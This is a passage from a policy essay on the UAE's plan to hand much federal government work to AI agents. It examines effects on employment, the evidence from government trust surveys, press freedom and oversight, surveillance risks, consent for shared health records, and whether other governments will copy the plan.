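An employer may keep a worker whose job an agent can do well, or dismiss workers before the agent is ready. The National noted that Amazon was cutting 14,000 corporate roles and Standard Chartered 7,000, and that both companies cited AI as a reason. The cuts are real, but the companies' explanation is weaker evidence, because investors might rather hear about AI than about falling sales or earlier overhiring.

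Demand for freelancers should change sooner than permanent employment, because clients can stop hiring freelancers they no longer need. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that clients wanted new combinations of skills. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This gives D'Souza's view some support, but simpler work could still be disappearing, and the people who win the new contracts may not be those who lost the old ones.

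A ministry has different incentives from a company or a client on Upwork. It does not profit from cutting staff, and it may value public employment for its own sake. It can also use the time agents save to shorten queues or examine difficult cases more carefully.

The UAE has not said in its official accounts of the plan whether it intends agents to replace civil servants or change their work. The accounts include no target for the number of federal jobs, no forecast of job losses and no promise that employees will keep their posts. The Cabinet told the teams in each federal body to raise productivity, which could mean producing more or employing fewer people. The August principle "human leads, AI enables" concerns who directs the work, so a ministry could follow it and still cut half its staff.

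Mohammad Al Gergawi claimed that training would give 80,000 employees the capacity of 800,000, which suggests that he expects the workforce to stay the same size and do more. But residents do not need ten times as many licence renewals, so if productivity in routine services rose anywhere near that much, the government would have to find much more work for its employees or eventually employ fewer of them.

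### Who would bear a loss

Most working Emiratis have public-sector jobs, and secure government employment is one of the main ways citizens share in the country's wealth. Dismissing many of them would be politically damaging. Foreign employees have less protection. Their right to live in the UAE usually depends on having a job, so those who lose theirs have a limited time to find another or leave, sometimes with a family and children in school.

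If agents reduce the need for staff, the government's easiest course would therefore be to let foreigners' contracts expire and buy less work from contractors, such as companies that run call centres. The training programme could widen this difference between citizens and foreigners. The 1,000 trainers must be citizens, and the November partnerships with technology companies are for Emirati employees, according to Ata. The Cabinet's original decision did not limit the programme by nationality, but the announcements do not say how many of the 80,000 are foreigners.

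Citizens could lose out too. A ministry that keeps all its Emirati employees might still hire fewer graduates each year, particularly for junior posts that involve checking documents and answering routine questions. This wouldn't show up in a count of dismissals. The young Emiratis affected would have to look for work in the private sector, where they would compete with foreigners who often accept lower pay.

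## Whether central power makes the plan safer, riskier or harder to copy

The UAE's rulers can order every federal ministry to adopt AI agents without first winning an election. Supporters and critics of the plan agree that this lets the country move fast. Supporters add that the rulers can make ministries work together, and that residents trust the state to act for them. Critics reply that few people in the UAE can expose an agent that goes wrong. Both sides expect other governments to follow, although many of those governments could not issue the same orders.

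### What central authority makes possible

The clearest example comes from the emirate of Abu Dhabi, not the federal government. In *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*, Rashid (2026) reported for Fortune on the emirate's plan to transform its digital services by 2027. The AutoGov feature in its TAMM app renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments. AutoGov started in October 2025, six months before the federal plan, and its work does not count toward the federal 50% target.

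Ruba Al Hassan, who directs strategy at Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, gave Rashid the example of car registration. The owner enters her preferences and consents once, and the app then handles renewals. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI*, published in July, described AutoGov as paying what residents owe "without being asked". That is slightly misleading, because AutoGov is optional and residents have to agree at the start.

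A service like this works only if departments share their records. Al Hassan said that visiting delegations from Europe and South Asia often ask how Abu Dhabi got everyone to cooperate. She described meetings where eight government bodies agree on a common goal before they begin to talk. Rashid's less flattering but more useful explanation is that Abu Dhabi spent years connecting its services and had the money and authority to make departments take part.

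That authority is an advantage for a government that wants to use agents. Software can't retrieve an insurance record if the department that holds it refuses to share it, and in many countries such a refusal can delay a project for years. The federal Cabinet used similar authority in November, when it told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira. But it gave that order a year after AutoGov started, so Abu Dhabi's success shows only what federal bodies might achieve later.

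Strong central control can also protect the public from a department's bad habits. Mohamed Al Askar, the director general of TAMM, told Axios about a feature that lets residents photograph a problem such as a broken streetlight. AI sends the photo to the responsible body, which cannot close the request until the resident confirms the repair. Without that rule, a department might close complaints on its own. The federal government could impose a similar rule on its agents, keeping an objection to a refused permit open until an official answers it.

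### What the trust figures measure

AutoGov depends on residents being comfortable with the government acting for them. When Rashid asked about trust, Al Hassan pointed to the government's record of keeping its promises, including during the pandemic. Rashid cited the Trust Barometer, an annual survey by the public relations firm Edelman, in which 86% of people in the UAE trusted their government to do the right thing, compared with 53% elsewhere.

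The gap is about as large as Rashid suggests. He attributes the 53% to "28 other countries", but Edelman (2026) surveyed 28 countries in total and included the UAE in the average. Without the UAE, the average would be 52%.

Sheikh Mohammed has made the favourable argument himself, calling trust "a form of national capital" that "enables faster progress" in Gulf News' *UAE ranks world's first trusted government*. This is plausible, since people who distrust their government are unlikely to let its software renew their documents and pay their bills. But the headline overstates the ranking. The UAE shared first place with China on an index that averages trust in government, business, the media and non-governmental organisations (Aletihad, 2026). Another country scored 89% on trust in government alone.

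The survey is weaker evidence about agents than it appears. Edelman asked people to rate their trust in government on a nine-point scale and counted the top four points as trust, so someone who chose six counts the same as someone who chose nine. It interviewed them in October and November 2025, five months before Sheikh Mohammed announced the 50% target. Respondents were judging the government in general and may never have considered whether software should decide on a residency application.

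It is also hard to know how freely people answer such a question in a country that imprisons critics. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) presents a way to look for fear in surveys. It takes how often people declined to answer questions about confidence in government, democracy and human rights, and subtracts how often the same people declined less sensitive questions, such as whether they were satisfied with their lives. People who are afraid should avoid the political questions more often.

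The difference averaged 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 points in full democracies. Most of the authoritarian samples looked normal, including the one from Kuwait, another Gulf monarchy. But among authoritarian countries, the difference was roughly two to four points larger where the ruler did not face an election, as in the UAE. The test also misses people who say they trust the government when they don't, because it detects only those who stay silent.

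The UAE would keep its lead even if many people had falsely claimed to trust the government. If a fifth of those who said they trusted it were hiding their distrust, the true figure would still be about 69%. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that assesses governments around the world, doesn't rely on Edelman and has reached a similar view. Its *BTI 2026* country report calls the UAE an absolute monarchy but describes trust in its government as very high.

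The more serious problem is that people can sincerely trust a government whose mistakes they never hear about. *How the World's Biggest PR Firm Helps Legitimize Repressive Regimes*, a journalist's account of investigating the firm, quotes its chief executive, Richard Edelman, as saying that single-party countries may score higher "because there's one line" from government and media. In Fortune (2025), he offered a second explanation, that trust tends to rise with economic growth. Both explanations could apply to the UAE. If the first does, an agent could wrongly refuse thousands of permits without lowering the country's trust score.

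Edelman also has a commercial interest in the region. The political scientists Dukalskis, Gläßel and Scharpf write in *PR firms are working for brutal regimes, and getting away with it* that the firm has had multiple contracts with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Those contracts are relevant when the UAE government cites Edelman's results, though they don't show that Edelman altered them. According to *An Untrustworthy Barometer* (2025), a report by the campaign group CAAD, Edelman left out the UAE, Saudi Arabia and China when it reanalysed its 2023 data on polarisation, because they lack political pluralism.

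The UAE's score on the four-institution index also differs widely by income, at 86 among the top quarter of earners and 66 among the bottom quarter. The lower score is still well above 50, the average for poorer people across all the countries. But low-paid foreign workers have the most to lose from a wrongly refused residency renewal, and a half-hour online survey may not reach many of them.

How people use AutoGov would be a better test of trust in agents. Abu Dhabi could publish the share of eligible residents who turn it on and the share who turn it off after it has acted for them. Al Hassan wrote in November that trust depends on human judgement and accountability, which a record of finished projects also does not guarantee.

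### Who could expose a faulty agent

The Decoder based its warning about weak oversight on the UAE's lack of democratic checks and its restricted press. The Dutch, Australian and American cases that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh cited show why democratic checks and a free press matter. A parliamentary inquiry, several lawsuits and public scandal forced those governments to change systems that the agencies running them had mostly defended.

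The UAE has much weaker versions of these institutions. It bans political parties, and all authority ultimately rests with seven hereditary rulers, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026*. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives the country 18 points out of 100. It scores the UAE at zero out of four on each of these questions:

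- whether the media are free and independent
- whether the judiciary is independent
- whether groups that work on human rights and governance can operate freely
- whether the government is open and transparent

Reporters Without Borders ranked the UAE 158th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2026, up from 164th in 2025, according to State Media Monitor's *UAE* (2026). The country remains in the group's worst category, "very serious". Reporters Without Borders also said that repression intensified in 2026, while the war in Iran was affecting the UAE.

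A new media law has concentrated control further. Federal Decree-Law No. 11 of 2025, in force since 1 January 2026, created a National Media Authority that answers to the Cabinet. The authority licenses and monitors the media, handles official messaging and runs the state news agency, WAM. A newspaper investigating a federal AI agent would therefore need a licence from the same body that distributes the government's announcements about that agent. Most of the main newspapers also have owners with ties to the state.

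Officials who notice a problem may hesitate to discuss it outside government. The UAE's criminal code prohibits sending government information to any organisation without a licence, according to an early 2024 essay by the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the technology industry. AI Now also says that Al Roeya, a newspaper owned by Sheikh Mansour's firm, dismissed most of its staff in 2022 because it had reported on public anger over energy prices.

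Suppose an agent starts refusing residency renewals for workers whose employer has changed its name. The workers can complain to the ministry, but its minister has to show fast adoption and may not want to report a failure. Workers in a country with a free press and strong unions could also go to a reporter or a union official, but in the UAE the complaint may go no further than the ministry.

Central power could let the UAE correct mistakes quickly, but only if its leaders hear about them. Once told of a fault, a minister could switch off the agent that afternoon and order staff to reopen every refused case. Democracies have often been much slower. Dutch parents, for example, waited years for parliament to recognise the injustice.

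The government's planned "control tower" for monitoring agents could help with that. It would more easily detect an agent that strays from its instructions than one that follows a bad rule, such as treating a renamed employer as missing. Ranjan, the IDC analyst, told Computer Weekly that bias was a particular concern in a multilingual, multicultural population like the UAE's. He called for continuous auditing of AI models, not only tests before launch. Auditors who could publish their findings would partly make up for the country's lack of independent journalism.

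### Surveillance before and since the plan

Critics also worry about what the state could do with the information its agents collect. The AI Now essay argues that national security was central to the UAE's AI policy well before the government announced any federal agents. Its main example is the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, now a partner in the federal project. The country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chaired G42 when AI Now was writing.

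AI Now links G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that it says was used for spying and mass surveillance. (The essay misprints the name as TikTok.) But the news report that AI Now cites calls ToTok only a "suspected" spying app in its headline, and reports that a co-creator defended it. AI Now also says that the UAE bought Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over phones, from the Israeli company NSO.

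This history is a reason to ask how the government will limit the use of residents' data, but it isn't evidence that the federal agents spy on anyone. The essay predates the agents by two years and doesn't cover tax audits or procurement.

Reports by rights groups since then suggest that the underlying conditions have not improved. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* describes how a court in 2025 upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents after a mass trial. One of them, the blogger Ahmed Mansoor, received 15 years. The authorities accused him and four others of using their online writing to support a terrorist organisation, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025*. The same report gives the UAE zero out of six on whether state surveillance of the internet respects users' privacy.

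Agents could make existing surveillance easier even if nobody designed them for it. To renew a permit without asking for documents, an agent needs to know where a person works, where she lives and who her relatives are. If ministries connect those records for tasks like this, the security services would find it easier to assemble them for surveillance. The government could show whether it had limited this by publishing a list of which bodies may search the connected records and for what reasons.

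The new decree-law on AI requires federal bodies to protect data and respect confidentiality, as Al Amir reported. That should deter an employee from looking up a neighbour's data. Whether it would restrain the state is less clear, because a resident would need to learn of the misuse and then find a court willing to rule against the government.

### A patient's record in Malaffi

The authority that makes a service convenient can also weaken a person's control over it, as with health records in Abu Dhabi. The emirate runs an exchange called Malaffi, through which hospitals and clinics share patients' records. Licensed health facilities must join unless exempt, and those that refuse can lose their licences. According to Rashid, the exchange held 3.5 billion clinical records from more than 3,000 facilities by August 2025.

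Malaffi is useful because participation is compulsory. A doctor in Al Ain seeing a woman about chest pain can read what a hospital in Abu Dhabi city found last year, including her allergies. AI tools can also estimate her risk of diabetes, heart failure or kidney disease before the appointment. Al Hassan told Rashid that diagnosis and treatment remain the doctor's job, because the doctor can add context.

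Abu Dhabi's rules allow facilities to share records through Malaffi without the patient's written consent, Rashid reported. Many people would accept that for treatment, since an unconscious patient cannot sign a form. But he found it unclear what permission the government needs when AI uses the same records later. The woman's record could serve several purposes, and the last two in this table are hypothetical:

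| Use of her record | Permission needed |
|---|---|
| A doctor at another clinic reads it to treat her | No written consent |
| AI estimates her risk of diabetes for that doctor | Unclear |
| AutoGov books a screening test because of the estimate | She must have turned on AutoGov, but it is unclear whether that covers use of the estimate |
| A company uses the record to train a new AI model | Unclear |

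A patient can ask the clinic that collected her record to limit sharing. But Rashid could not establish whether she can refuse the AI analysis and still let her doctors see the record. If she can't, her only way to avoid a risk score may be to hide her medical history from the people treating her. Few patients would do that, so a high participation rate would be weak evidence that they agree with the analysis.

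Abu Dhabi could solve this by letting patients consent to treatment and AI analysis separately. It could also tell them when a new organisation or AI system uses their records. Some patients would opt out, and the predictions might become less accurate for groups that did so more often. The emirate could measure any loss of accuracy.

The December decree-law would not settle the question, because it covers federal bodies and Malaffi belongs to an emirate. The planned federal law on AI in healthcare might, since it will deal with patients' rights. Mira will raise a similar problem at the federal level when it starts to combine information from different ministries. A resident who asks Mira to renew a passport has not necessarily agreed to every later use of the combined file.

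### Whether other governments will follow

Sheikh Mohammed hopes the project will inspire the world, while Ramos and Stojmenova Duh fear that it will put pressure on other governments. All three assume that others will copy it. The early predictions appeared in April and May, before anyone could have seen results, and the people who made them did not name a government that had adopted a similar target.

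Copying is easiest to see inside the UAE, where Dubai has started its own agentic AI programmes, including one for government bodies that The National reported in October. These programmes are weak evidence of the plan's appeal because Sheikh Mohammed leads both the federal and Dubai governments.

TAMM has drawn more independent interest. Axios reported that Al Askar and his department host "a parade of ministers" from other governments who want to replicate it. But Axios didn't name those governments or report that any had built a similar app. Ministers who want an app that renews car registrations also may not want to hand half of their government's work to agents.

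Other Gulf states are the most likely to copy the plan closely. Computer Weekly asked whether other members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies, would feel compelled to match the UAE, and Ranjan thought they probably would. He said these governments had compared themselves for the past decade by how many services they offered online and how many people used digital identities. He expects "agentic readiness" to replace those measures.

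His reasoning is persuasive because the Gulf states already compete in this way and their rulers have considerable power over their ministries. But they won't necessarily all adopt a 50% target. A neighbour could compete on the number of agents it runs or the speed of its services, without setting a deadline it might miss.

Axios was much more doubtful that democracies could make similar changes. It attributed the UAE's progress partly to a royal family with power over both the state and the economy, and wrote that changes on this scale "couldn't be replicated in a democracy". That claim is too sweeping if it refers to the technology. The Week pointed out that India, a democracy, already has Aadhaar for digital identity, UPI for payments and DigiLocker for official documents. It suggested that agents could build on these systems to coordinate welfare, licence renewals and complaints across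 departments.

The claim is stronger if it refers to the speed and breadth of the UAE's plan. India divides power among the national government, the states and local bodies, so a prime minister could not simply order all of them to connect their services within two years. An agent that wrongly refused one in every thousand residents would also affect far more people in India, about 1.4 million compared with about 9,400 in the UAE. The Week therefore favoured a more limited version for India, in which agents find cases and recommend action while officials make the consequential decisions.

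Democracy does not guarantee good oversight either. India ranked 157th in the 2026 press freedom index, one place above the UAE, according to Dawn (2026). But India's opposition parties can question a minister about a faulty system, while opposition parties are illegal in the UAE.

Some of the obstacles to copying the plan exist to protect people. In Idaho, a court ordered the state to reveal how it calculated care budgets. Such orders slow a project down, but they also give families a chance to find mistakes. A democratic government that wanted to match the UAE's timetable would have to limit court challenges or finish much of the legal work beforehand. It would probably do better to copy individual services, starting with simple renewals.

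Any government that copies the plan will need to know what failed in the UAE as well as what worked. Visiting ministers can watch a demonstration of TAMM renewing a registration, but it won't show them how often a federal agent misreads a document or how long a wrongly refused applicant waits. Unless the UAE publishes those figures, other countries may copy its deadline and repeat its mistakes.
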